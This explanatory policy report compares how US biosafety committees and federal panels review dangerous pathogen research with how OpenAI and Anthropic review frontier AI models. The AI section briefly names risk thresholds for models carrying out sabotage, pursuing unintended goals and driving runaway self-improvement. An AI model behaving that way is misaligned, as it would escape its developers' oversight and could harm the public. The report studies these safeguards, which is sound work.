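The panel reviews 21 of the 100 projects (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21). Each filter catches at least half of the projects it receives, but nearly four-fifths of the 100 still don't reach the panel. If the funder's committee caught every project it received, the panel would review 42. If all three filters caught 90 per cent, it would review about 73.

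The panel's caseload can be used to estimate how many projects qualified only if the pass rate at each filter is known. If the invented rates were true, four reviewed projects would imply about 19 that qualified. If 90 per cent passed each filter, four would imply only five or six. Nobody has measured the real rates, so the panel's four cases are consistent with either estimate.

The example also assumes that the funder checks only the projects that investigators have flagged. The 2012 policy, however, required agencies to check every proposal for DURC themselves, which can catch projects that investigators miss. If the funder's staff caught 70 per cent of the 40 missed projects, they would add 28 to the 42 in the table. The committee would then receive 70 projects and refer 35, two-thirds more than before, even though no one had become better at spotting danger.

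If researchers redesign projects to remove the risk, the table should be read differently, but the panel's caseload stays the same. Suppose 15 of the 21 projects lost at the committee dropped out because researchers had removed the dangerous experiments. Then only six would have gone ahead with the risk intact after reaching the committee, but the panel would still have reviewed 21.

### EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan grant

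Three public disputes show how these filters worked on real projects. All three involved viruses that were not among the 15 agents in the DURC policies, so those policies required no review, however dangerous the result might be, and the arguments were about the other filters.

The best-known dispute concerns an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation based in New York, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses could spread to people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Referral to the panel depended on NIH's own judgement, and the dispute was over whether its staff should have referred this project.

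NIH officials gave GAO two reasons for not doing so. No one had shown that the bat viruses in the study could infect humans, so they did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen. The officials also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in humans. The first reason is weak on its own because HHS's definition depends on what an experiment produces, so the decision rests mainly on the officials' prediction about the experiments.

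NIH did see some risk. After EcoHealth reported in the project's second year that it had made hybrid viruses, NIH added a grant condition requiring the researchers to stop if a hybrid grew faster than the original virus by more than a set amount. Officials chose growth as a warning sign because they lacked data on how virulent or transmissible the new viruses were. Despite this uncertainty, they did not ask the panel to review the project.

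According to U.S. Right to Know, one experiment in Wuhan produced a virus with 10,000 times the initial viral load, and critics in Congress and some biosecurity experts said the experiment had escaped proper oversight. NIH replied that the result was unexpected. This answers the charge that its staff broke the referral rule, which covered only what they could reasonably anticipate. But the rule was flawed, because the framework had no step for referring a project after a surprising result.

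NIH and EcoHealth also disagreed about who had failed to act on the result. NIH said EcoHealth had not reported the growth promptly, as the grant required. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in its annual report in 2018 and that NIH had raised no objection. NIH later concluded that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored its partners, and in August 2022 it ended the Wuhan part of the award. The Wuhan institute did not hand over the laboratory notes NIH had asked for. None of this shows that the project caused COVID-19, which is a separate question from whether NIH should have referred the project for review.

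### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a study of a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. GAO noted that the select agent rules did not apply because the hybrid contained no material from the older SARS virus. The dispute was about an earlier step, whether the university should have told NIAID about the experiment before doing it.

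An official at NIAID said publicly that the university had not described this work in its grant applications or progress reports. She said the institute would have wanted to discuss the work in advance and could have sent it for department-level review if it met the definition.

The university replied that it had no duty to tell NIAID, because federal grants had helped develop tools for the study but had not paid for the experiment directly. Its own biosafety committee and Boston's public health commission had approved the work. It also denied that the researchers had made the virus more dangerous, noting that the hybrid killed fewer mice than the original 2020 strain.

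Critics compared the hybrid with Omicron, the milder strain that supplied part of it, and by that measure it was more lethal. The framework's test is whether someone has enhanced "a pathogen", but it doesn't specify which parent to use for the comparison when a virus has two. The university also had a point about funding. If the experiment was not under consideration for HHS funding, the framework did not apply to it, even though it took place at an institution that received federal grants. The project was reviewed by a local committee, but not by anyone outside Boston who could have weighed its risks for everyone else.

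### The mpox proposal at NIAID

The third dispute concerned research in the government's own laboratories. In 2022 a senior NIAID scientist told a journalist about a planned mpox experiment that could have given the milder strain then spreading around the world some properties of a deadlier one. GAO puts the deadlier strain's death rate at about 10 per cent, and only that strain is a select agent. The House Energy and Commerce Committee opened an investigation.

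In June 2024 the committee's Republican staff published a report accusing HHS and NIH of misleading them. According to the report, officials had said that nobody had formally proposed the experiment, but records showed that NIH's internal reviewers had approved it in 2015. HHS replied that the experiment had never taken place and that the committee was looking for a problem where there was none. The staff were not satisfied, because they had seen no documents proving that the experiment hadn't happened. Their report came from one party's investigation in a bitter political fight, but it can both be true that NIH approved the experiment and that it never took place, since scientists don't carry out every experiment they have permission to do.

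The dispute was over NIH's internal review, which replaces both the university and the grant officer when NIH's own scientists do the work. Reviewers who gave an approval in 2015 could not have referred the project to the P3CO panel, because the framework did not exist until 2017. The framework then covered proposals from NIH's own laboratories as well as from outside applicants. But NIH did not update its policy to require its internal review entity to assess proposed in-house research for ePPPs until September 2022, the month the mpox plan became public.

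## Who staffs biosecurity committees, and what records and penalties stand behind them?

NIH requires an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) to have at least five members with suitable expertise. At least two must come from outside the institution and represent the local community, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a review of the field. The institution appoints all the members, including those from outside. *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), an investigation by the science magazine Undark, found that the community members are often scientists or biosafety experts themselves. They may be less likely than other local residents to question whether the work should be done at all, but they can ask better questions about it. At a Columbia University meeting that Undark's reporter watched, a community member with a background in clinical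 research asked whether a laboratory could keep SARS and MERS viruses from mingling.

The 2014 policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) required an institutional review entity (IRE) to have at least five members. Together, they had to understand the science, the government's policies and risk management. Members had to step aside when the IRE reviewed a project they were involved in.

Committee work is heavy, and most scientists do it on top of their own research. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who joined Virginia Tech's IBC in 2007 and later chaired it, told Undark that each research plan ran 50 to 100 pages. He assigned plans to members who knew the subject, and if nobody at the university did, he asked someone at another institution. As chair, he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work wasn't good enough while he was seeking tenure, which depended on the approval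 of senior colleagues. Adelman concluded that IBCs can be effective with a committed chair and strong support from the university. Without that support, a junior chair has good reason to ask for small changes rather than refuse a plan.

### Paid staff and their time

NIH's guidelines specify who must sit on an IBC but not what paid staff should support it. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national survey, found that 57 per cent of institutions had at least one full-time employee for the IBC, compared with 85 per cent for the ethics board that reviews human-subjects research and 86 per cent for the animal-care committee. Many IBCs presumably rely on the biosafety officers who inspect laboratories and advise researchers, since 83 per cent of institutions had at least one full-time employee for that work. But at most institutions the biosafety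 officers report to a different administrative unit from the IBC.

For *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024), Gillum, Tran and colleagues sent a survey in spring 2024 to 1,096 people drawn from the main US biosafety association and NIH's list of contacts for institutional biosafety committees. At least part of the survey was answered by 541 people, 520 of them in the United States. Of the 295 who described how they divided their time, 205 spent about three-quarters or more of it on biosafety (preventing accidents), while only 17 spent that much on biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse).

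Fifty of 407 respondents said they did not know whether their workplace did research subject to the DURC policy. Sixty-three said their workplace did research that might generate an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP), although HHS's panel for such work had reviewed only a handful of projects. These responses can't be compared directly with the panel's count, because several respondents could work at the same institution, the research might not have had HHS funding, and "may generate" is a looser test than the one NIH applied. Still, they suggest that local staff see possible ePPP work in more places than the panel's record would indicate.

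Respondents from institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to report DURC. Institutions that do dangerous work probably hire more biosafety staff, but larger teams may also recognise DURC that a single overworked officer would miss. The survey can't separate these explanations. If the second is even partly right, a small institution that reports no DURC may not have looked hard enough.

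Biosafety teams have grown, at least among survey respondents. Tran (2025), in *Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals*, combined responses from a 2024 survey with four earlier surveys. The share of respondents who worked alone fell from 30 per cent in 2013 to 18 per cent in 2024, while the share in teams of five or more rose from 21 to 37 per cent. But many now fit biosafety around other duties. The share who spent no more than a quarter of their time on it rose from 25 per cent in 2013 to 39 per cent in 2023. Over the same decade, the DURC policy gave biosafety officers more to do, including identifying DURC, preparing risk mitigation plans and training researchers in the rules.

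The evidence on training for committee members is older and weaker. Undark describes surveys of hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010, in which many of the committees that replied were not giving their members the training that NIH required. Many also approved research through quick reviews without the full committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the IBC. These findings concern training in general, and it is unknown how much instruction members receive in recognising misuse, as opposed to choosing the right containment.

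According to GAO, committee members at the federal health agencies' own laboratories use forms to check whether a project involves the pathogens and experimental effects named in the policies, and at CDC and NIH they also discuss the project with the researcher. The forms help members identify listed pathogens but are less useful for judging how an outsider could misuse the results, which is where a trained member would matter most.

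### When the IBC is also the IRE

An institution that uses its IBC as its IRE gets a committee that already knows its laboratories and researchers. The members have often read the research plan for the containment review, so they can raise a concern about misuse without waiting for someone to refer the project to a separate committee. A small university also avoids finding experts for a second committee that might have almost nothing to review.

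The National Research Council similarly recommended in 2004 that IBCs be the first line of review for research that could be misused. Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, opposed the idea. In a news article that GMWatch reposted as *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), he said that institutions were ill prepared for the new role and that broadening the committees' remit was potentially dangerous.

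His objection has some force because the two reviews need different expertise. Members chosen for their knowledge of ventilation and protective equipment may know little about how someone could misuse a published result. If misuse comes up at the end of a long meeting about containment, the committee might discuss it for only a few minutes.

An IBC may also miss work that an IRE should review, because an experiment can be DURC without involving any of the genetic engineering that NIH requires IBCs to review. Many institutions have addressed this by reviewing more than the rules require. Most respondents to the national survey said that their IBC reviewed biological hazards beyond those NIH required, and in the survey by Gillum and colleagues, about half of the academic respondents said that their institution checked experiments for DURC even when the US policy did not apply.

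NIH expects IBCs to release their minutes, but a frank discussion of how to misuse an experiment might help someone do it. The committee can remove sensitive passages, though outsiders then can't tell from the minutes whether the members considered misuse seriously.

### What early surveys of minutes found

The Sunshine Project produced the best-known evidence on how IBCs worked in practice. In 2004 Hammond asked 390 committees for their minutes, which NIH's guidelines required them to release on request. Many refused, and some had little to release. Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, told Congress what he had found:

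- Utah State University said its IBC had approved at least 48 research plans before anyone had organised the committee. It held its first meeting after Hammond asked for minutes.
- Rockefeller University's IBC met once in 2003, to review one project. Its previous meeting was in 1998.
- The University of Georgia's IBC never reviewed experiments at a nearby federal laboratory that recreated the major genes of the 1918 influenza virus.

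Hammond picked these cases to make an argument, so they don't show how common the problem was. His 2006 survey gives a better idea. He asked every IBC registered with NIH for three years of minutes and selected 100 institutions with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two highest levels of containment. Then he searched federal databases for grants that seemed to require such a laboratory and checked the minutes for a review of each grant.

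| What the minutes showed | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Review of all the grants found | 2 |
| Review of at least half, but not all | 11 |
| Review of fewer than half | 28 |
| Review of none | 27 |
| No relevant grants found in the databases | 32 |

Hammond emphasised that he could verify full review at only 2 of the 100 institutions. A fairer figure is 2 of 68, which excludes the 32 where he found no grants to check. Even so, he found no review of any relevant grant in the minutes at 27 of those 68.

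Research missing from the minutes may still have been reviewed. Some minutes had too little detail to identify a project, and one medical school in Texas put any details in separate annexes. Only 27 per cent of the 100 institutions routinely named the organisms in their minutes, although NIH had instructed them to. But an institution can't use minutes that don't identify the pathogen to show that its committee considered the risk.

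In May 2004, after a number of queries about preparing and releasing minutes, the director of NIH's biotechnology office sent the committees a memo, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004). NIH issued further guidance on the content of minutes in February 2007. According to the article on GMWatch, NIH and the committees said that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines. That could explain poor minutes, but it could not explain why one committee went five years without meeting.

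Margaret Race, an ecologist who had worked on the tables with Hammond, was similarly harsh in a talk at Stanford University, *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (Race, 2008). She drew on several years of survey data from hundreds of institutions and called for the system to be improved or replaced immediately. Neither she nor Hammond measured the quality of review directly, and a committee that keeps detailed minutes can still make a bad decision. According to Hammond, the University of Wisconsin's IBC approved work with genetic copies of the whole Ebola virus at a lower containment level than NIH's guidelines required, and NIH, which had funded the research, did not notice.

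### Minutes online since June 2025

Minutes remained hard to get long after these surveys. In autumn 2021, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. Six weeks later, it had received none. Four institutions eventually sent minutes, and a fifth had them ready after nearly five months.

In 2025 NIH stopped relying on requests and began expecting institutions to post the approved minutes of every IBC meeting held on or after June 1, 2025, on a public website. NIH also publishes the name and role of each member of every active committee. Florida Atlantic University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* page quotes the terms, under which an institution should post minutes immediately after approval and any permitted redactions. The university had posted minutes for six meetings from June to December 2025. Kansas State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes*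 page lists a meeting every month from June 2025 into early 2026.

The new minutes can still contain very little detail. Nova Southeastern University (2025) posted minutes of a June 13 video meeting that list who attended, whether they could vote and whether they were affiliated with the university. Only one of the seven was unaffiliated. The committee renewed a project on a nebulised treatment by five votes to none, and the only entry under "discussion" is a note that one member had not yet arrived. This entry doesn't show whether anyone considered a risk, though a yearly renewal may not need much discussion and the first review could have been thorough.

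Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of the minutes posted since June 2025. A researcher could use them to repeat Hammond's comparison of grants and minutes without writing to hundreds of institutions, and could also count how often committees asked for changes. Such a study would miss any discussion of misuse by an IRE that meets separately.

### What the agencies keep to themselves

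NIH now asks universities to be more open than the federal health agencies are about their own decisions. GAO found in a 2026 audit that these agencies share the outcomes of their risk reviews with others in government, as in their December 2024 report to the White House on DURC projects, but not with the public.

FDA's reason was that no rule required publication. ASPR and NIH officials said their websites already explained parts of the process, such as the criteria reviewers use, but readers can't learn from a list of criteria how often projects failed to meet them. CDC's caution about security and proprietary information is a reason to withhold some details, but not totals.

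GAO concluded that HHS only partly met its standard for transparency. HHS replied that all dangerous gain-of-function research was suspended. It promised to be open about the scope of the research and the precautions once a new policy was in place.

### Loss of funding

Before July 2026, the main penalty behind both kinds of local review was the loss of federal money. In December 2004, NIH reminded institutions that if they broke its guidelines on genetic research, it could suspend or end their funding for that type of work, or require them to get its approval before starting any such project. An institution that failed to comply with the 2014 DURC policy could lose funding for the project in question and for its other life-science research.

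For that to happen, the funder had to find out about the failure, judge it serious and decide to act. NIH was unlikely to find out on its own. Jessica Tucker, then a senior NIH official, told Undark that NIH did not audit IBCs because that was not its role as a funder. It dealt with problems as they arose. NIH did offer institutions a checklist for evaluating their own committees, which NIH (2014) describes as a voluntary exercise. According to Hammond, the only regular report NIH required from an IBC was a list of members with their résumés.

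NIH's response could be mild, as it was with the Institute for Genomic Research in Maryland, later part of the Venter Institute. Hammond complained in July 2004 that the institute's IBC hardly ever met. When NIH asked, the institute admitted that nine projects had not gone through proper registration or review. Some involved the bacteria that cause plague and glanders. The IBC reviewed the projects after the fact in January 2005, and an NIH official phoned to confirm that it had. In May, NIH thanked the institute for its attention to compliance and closed the case. By October 2007, Hammond had filed about 150 complaints with NIH and could not identify any case in which the agency had suspended an institution's funding over its IBC.

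NIH was sometimes stricter. In 2007 it decided Virginia Tech's IBC was not functioning properly and made the members re-evaluate all the relevant campus research. Adelman said researchers there had been used to a rubber stamp and took some time to adjust. NIH could therefore force changes without withdrawing funding, at least when it knew about a problem and the university wanted to keep its grants.

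Companies without NIH funding could withdraw from NIH's register. Hammond complained in November 2006 about 40 private-sector IBCs that had refused to release minutes. By the following September, eight had provided at least some, and 17 had withdrawn without providing any. NIH had not replied to nine of the complaints. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, a proposal for a new regulator, points out that without legislation the government can only invite privately funded researchers to take part in DURC oversight.

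There seems to be no public case of an institution losing money for failing to carry out a dual-use review. The closest is probably EcoHealth Alliance, which lost the Wuhan part of its grant in 2022, but NIH's complaint was that EcoHealth had monitored its partners poorly. The absence of penalties could mean that institutions followed the DURC policy, or that nobody checked. NIH's record with IBCs makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

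NIH also has reasons to hesitate before ending a university's funding. Doing so would stop useful research by people who had done nothing wrong, and NIH exists to support that research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has served on its IBC for 20 years, told Undark that the system has a built-in conflict of interest because institutions review their own research. He wants an independent agency to enforce biosafety by law. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, replied that institutions have their own reasons to avoid a weak committee, since it can lead to trouble in many ways. In her experience, weak programmes are rare.

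### Rules with the force of law

Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, legally require an IBC at any institution that does recombinant DNA research, regardless of who funds it. In Boston, research at the two highest containment levels also needs approval from a committee convened by the city's public health commission. The city council has 30 days to examine the riskiest projects and raise concerns, but by early 2022 it had never used that power, according to a Boston University official. In Hammond's survey of 20 leading biotechnology companies, only two both registered an IBC with NIH and released its minutes, and both were based in Cambridge. Two companies are weak evidence, but we would expect this result if legal requirements work better than voluntary rules.

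The select agent rules apply nationwide under a 2002 law. A laboratory that handles a listed pathogen has to register and get federal clearance for the staff who work with it. CDC can order the laboratory to stop work or refer violations that lead to fines. These powers don't depend on whether a university wants to keep its grants.

In 2006 a Texas A&M University researcher who lacked federal clearance caught brucellosis, a disease caused by a listed bacterium, and the university did not report it. CDC missed the case in a routine inspection later that year. It became public only after the Sunshine Project obtained documents under the state's public records law. CDC then returned in April and July 2007, found further violations and ordered the university to stop work with listed pathogens.

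Hammond asked two more Texas universities for their records of accidents with dangerous pathogens, and both produced reports they had sent to CDC after the Texas A&M story broke. Both said they had no record of any incident before April 2007, not even a false alarm. He thought the case might have prompted them to start reporting accidents, but he also suspected that they had been hiding earlier records or had never kept any.

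## How are AI developers' internal review bodies set up?

A biosafety committee can go years without meeting if nobody sends it a project. AI developers have reduced this problem by tying review to events that the whole company will notice, such as the launch of a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a safety framework that sets out when a review happens and who takes part. Executives at both companies usually make the final decision.

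OpenAI's review body is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice. The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

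Before a launch, the SAG reads one report on the model's abilities and another on the planned protections. It judges how much risk would remain and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained when it updated the framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions. According to OpenAI (2025), this committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, a power that HHS's P3CO panel never had.

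Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff write a Risk Report on the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment should go ahead. They send their decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic created to help choose its directors and keep the company to its public mission.

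| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A planned frontier release, with stricter rules at the High and Critical thresholds | A deadline every three to six months, a much more capable public model, or a much riskier internal one |
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff who report on abilities and safeguards | Staff experts who write the Risk Report |
| Who advises | The SAG | Other staff and, usually, trusted outsiders |
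| Who decides | Company leadership | The chief executive and the RSO |
| Who can overrule them | The board's safety committee can delay a release | The board and the trust must approve some reports, but only learn of other decisions afterwards |
| What is recorded | Reports on abilities and safeguards | The full Risk Report and staff feedback on it |
| What is published | Findings with each frontier release | The Risk Report, with any redactions disclosed |

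In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This changed who prepares the company's evidence. The SAG can keep the same powers, but it still needs people with the time and skill to test models properly, just as a university committee needs its biosafety officers.

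### Review without a referral

OpenAI knows when it is about to launch a model, so its engineers don't have to suspect their own work of being dangerous for a review to start, whereas the virologist did. Each major launch also gives the reviewers a new case, so they get more regular practice than the P3CO panel's members did.

Anthropic goes further by scheduling regular reviews. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has launched anything. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model too. Smaller launches can go ahead between reports with only a system card, the technical document Anthropic publishes about a new model.

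When reviews are frequent, reviewers who have approved nine similar models may pay less attention to the tenth. Staff who have planned a launch will also expect an answer by a certain date. University committees have milder versions of these problems with yearly renewals, partly because universities don't usually have millions of customers waiting for the result.

### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold?

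A launch is easy to recognise, but a capability threshold can be as hard to apply as the phrase "reasonably anticipated" was in biology. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds:

- models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- models with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
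- models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, including AI research itself.

None of these is specifically about cyberattacks, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a risk tier for cyber offence, alongside tiers for weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

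Automated research is probably the hardest of Anthropic's thresholds to measure. The company considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold (3 × 3). At double the speed, one year's gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

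Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Reasonable people could disagree about every part of this test.

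Anthropic changed the test twice in 2026. In April it clarified that the test referred to the speed of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace the same. The company said it wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace would not be a sign of that. The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic changed the test as its models were getting close to meeting it.

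In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

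On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was not certain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the public version leaves out important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one the company has concluded crosses this threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, this requirement may not apply yet.

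*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls "highly capable" a very high bar. Anthropic itself also decides whether the definition is met. A developer that was slow to recognise a dangerous ability would be slow to get outside help with it, and Anthropic has told investors that it noticed past accelerations in its research only after they had happened.

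### Training, testing and internal use

A review tied to a launch can miss everything that happens before the launch. The two frameworks treat this period differently, and neither covers all of it.

- **Training runs:** OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development, so it can affect how the company trains a model. A model just below that threshold escapes the rule, however close it comes. Anthropic's RSO approves "relevant" development decisions, but the company doesn't need to publish a Risk Report before it starts training.
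- **Evaluations:** Testers may give a model tools and network access before anyone has decided whether to deploy it. Anthropic's policy treats tests as a source of evidence about risk and does not require a separate review of whether a test is itself safe to run.
- **Internal deployment:** Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model only if the company decides that it could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, through misalignment (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) or automated research. Any model doing large-scale research with full autonomy counts automatically.

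Anthropic's rule on internal models also leaves a gap, because engineers can use a new model before the company has to publish an analysis of its risks. The company has 30 days to publish the analysis after concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but the policy sets no separate deadline for reaching that conclusion. If engineers started using a model on February 1 and the company reached its conclusion on March 1, they could have used the model for two months by the time the analysis was due on March 31. The next Risk Report would have to explain the decision to use the model, but only after the fact.

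Anthropic's practice is broader than its written policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the company reviews models before deploying them internally. By the end of November, Anthropic had also begun to assess risks during training and internal use of its models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

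The company has also announced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The wait would give reviewers a chance to find a problem before the model affects later models. But it applies to one kind of internal use, and a company that adopts such a rule voluntarily can shorten or drop it.

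### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. If the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed temporary measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level. That level did not depend on what other companies were doing.

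Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy on February 24, saying it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The new version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic won't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If Anthropic stopped work to improve its safeguards while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if Anthropic had continued. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also come to think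 that listing the exact controls for future models in advance was too rigid.

In place of the old promise, the policy has commitments that depend on competitors:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead:** when it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay work as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. It no longer has to delay once it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
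- **If competitors are careful:** when it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their overall protections, and will delay work until it does.
- **If a competitor has a better safeguard:** when Anthropic could adopt something similar at the same cost or less, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

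These commitments don't require a delay in the situation that worried Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so. But it was always free to pause, and the old promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when pausing would hurt the company.

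The rewrite adds some scrutiny in a close race. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must now both approve the Risk Report, though no rule requires them to refuse. The company must also describe its competitors' abilities and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. GovAI notes that this lets Anthropic signal that the risk from the industry is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed.

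The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also objected that a separate framework, written to comply with the law, had no binding provisions on internal deployment.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agreed that these had been costly, but thought that other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Amodei's examples are good evidence that the company sometimes chooses restraint, but they don't address Calvin's complaint about what it is required to do when it would rather not.

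Whether Anthropic was justified in rewriting its policy depends largely on what would happen if one leading developer paused. Its argument is strongest if competitors would continue at full speed and Anthropic would lose its influence over safety, and much weaker if a pause would lead others to slow down or prompt governments to act. Nobody had tested this when Anthropic made the change, because the old policy had never forced it to pause.

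### How independent are the reviewers?

Neither OpenAI's SAG nor Anthropic's RSO is structurally separate from the company, so neither meets GAO's standard of independence.

The SAG's members are OpenAI leaders. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI brought all its safety governance under the group in a 2025 reorganisation. The group's chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, and its leadership rotated every year. OpenAI said the rotation would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. It could also make a chair more cautious about delaying the product of a colleague she expected to work with again a year later. Zach Adelman, a junior committee chair at Virginia Tech, was in a similar position.

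OpenAI's board has more protection from commercial pressure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over the company's restructuring, describes the terms on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation. In safety and security decisions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. That should stop them from weighing a safety problem against lost revenue. But the duty applies to directors, and most cases reach them only after the SAG has advised and executives have acted on its advice.

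Anthropic's RSO is Sam McCandlish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He co-founded the company, which went public in November 2026, and presumably owns many of its shares. Anthropic applies a much stricter standard to outsiders who review its Risk Reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals can't be related to anyone who works there. Neither of the two people who approve the report would meet that standard.

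The Long-Term Benefit Trust provides some separation. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. But the review usually comes after the decision, which limits what it can achieve. The chief executive and the RSO approve the report, then send it to the board and the trust. The outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and the trust see the report.

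### Who can make a company comply?

OpenAI's board committee can delay a release, which gives it some of the enforcement authority that GAO looks for. The company's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, like the P3CO panel. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse to approve a development or deployment decision, which is more authority than a typical biosafety officer has. But he shares responsibility for the final decision with the chief executive, and the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

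Anthropic has several ways to find out whether it is breaking its own rules. It shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, any of whom could object. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the company promises not to retaliate. The board receives an update on these reports every three months, and at least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

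The policy has no fixed penalty for a violation. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes several times when it fell short in the first year. For example, it completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It improved how it tracked compliance and extended the missed deadline from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but a university could not have extended a deadline set by the NIH on its own authority.

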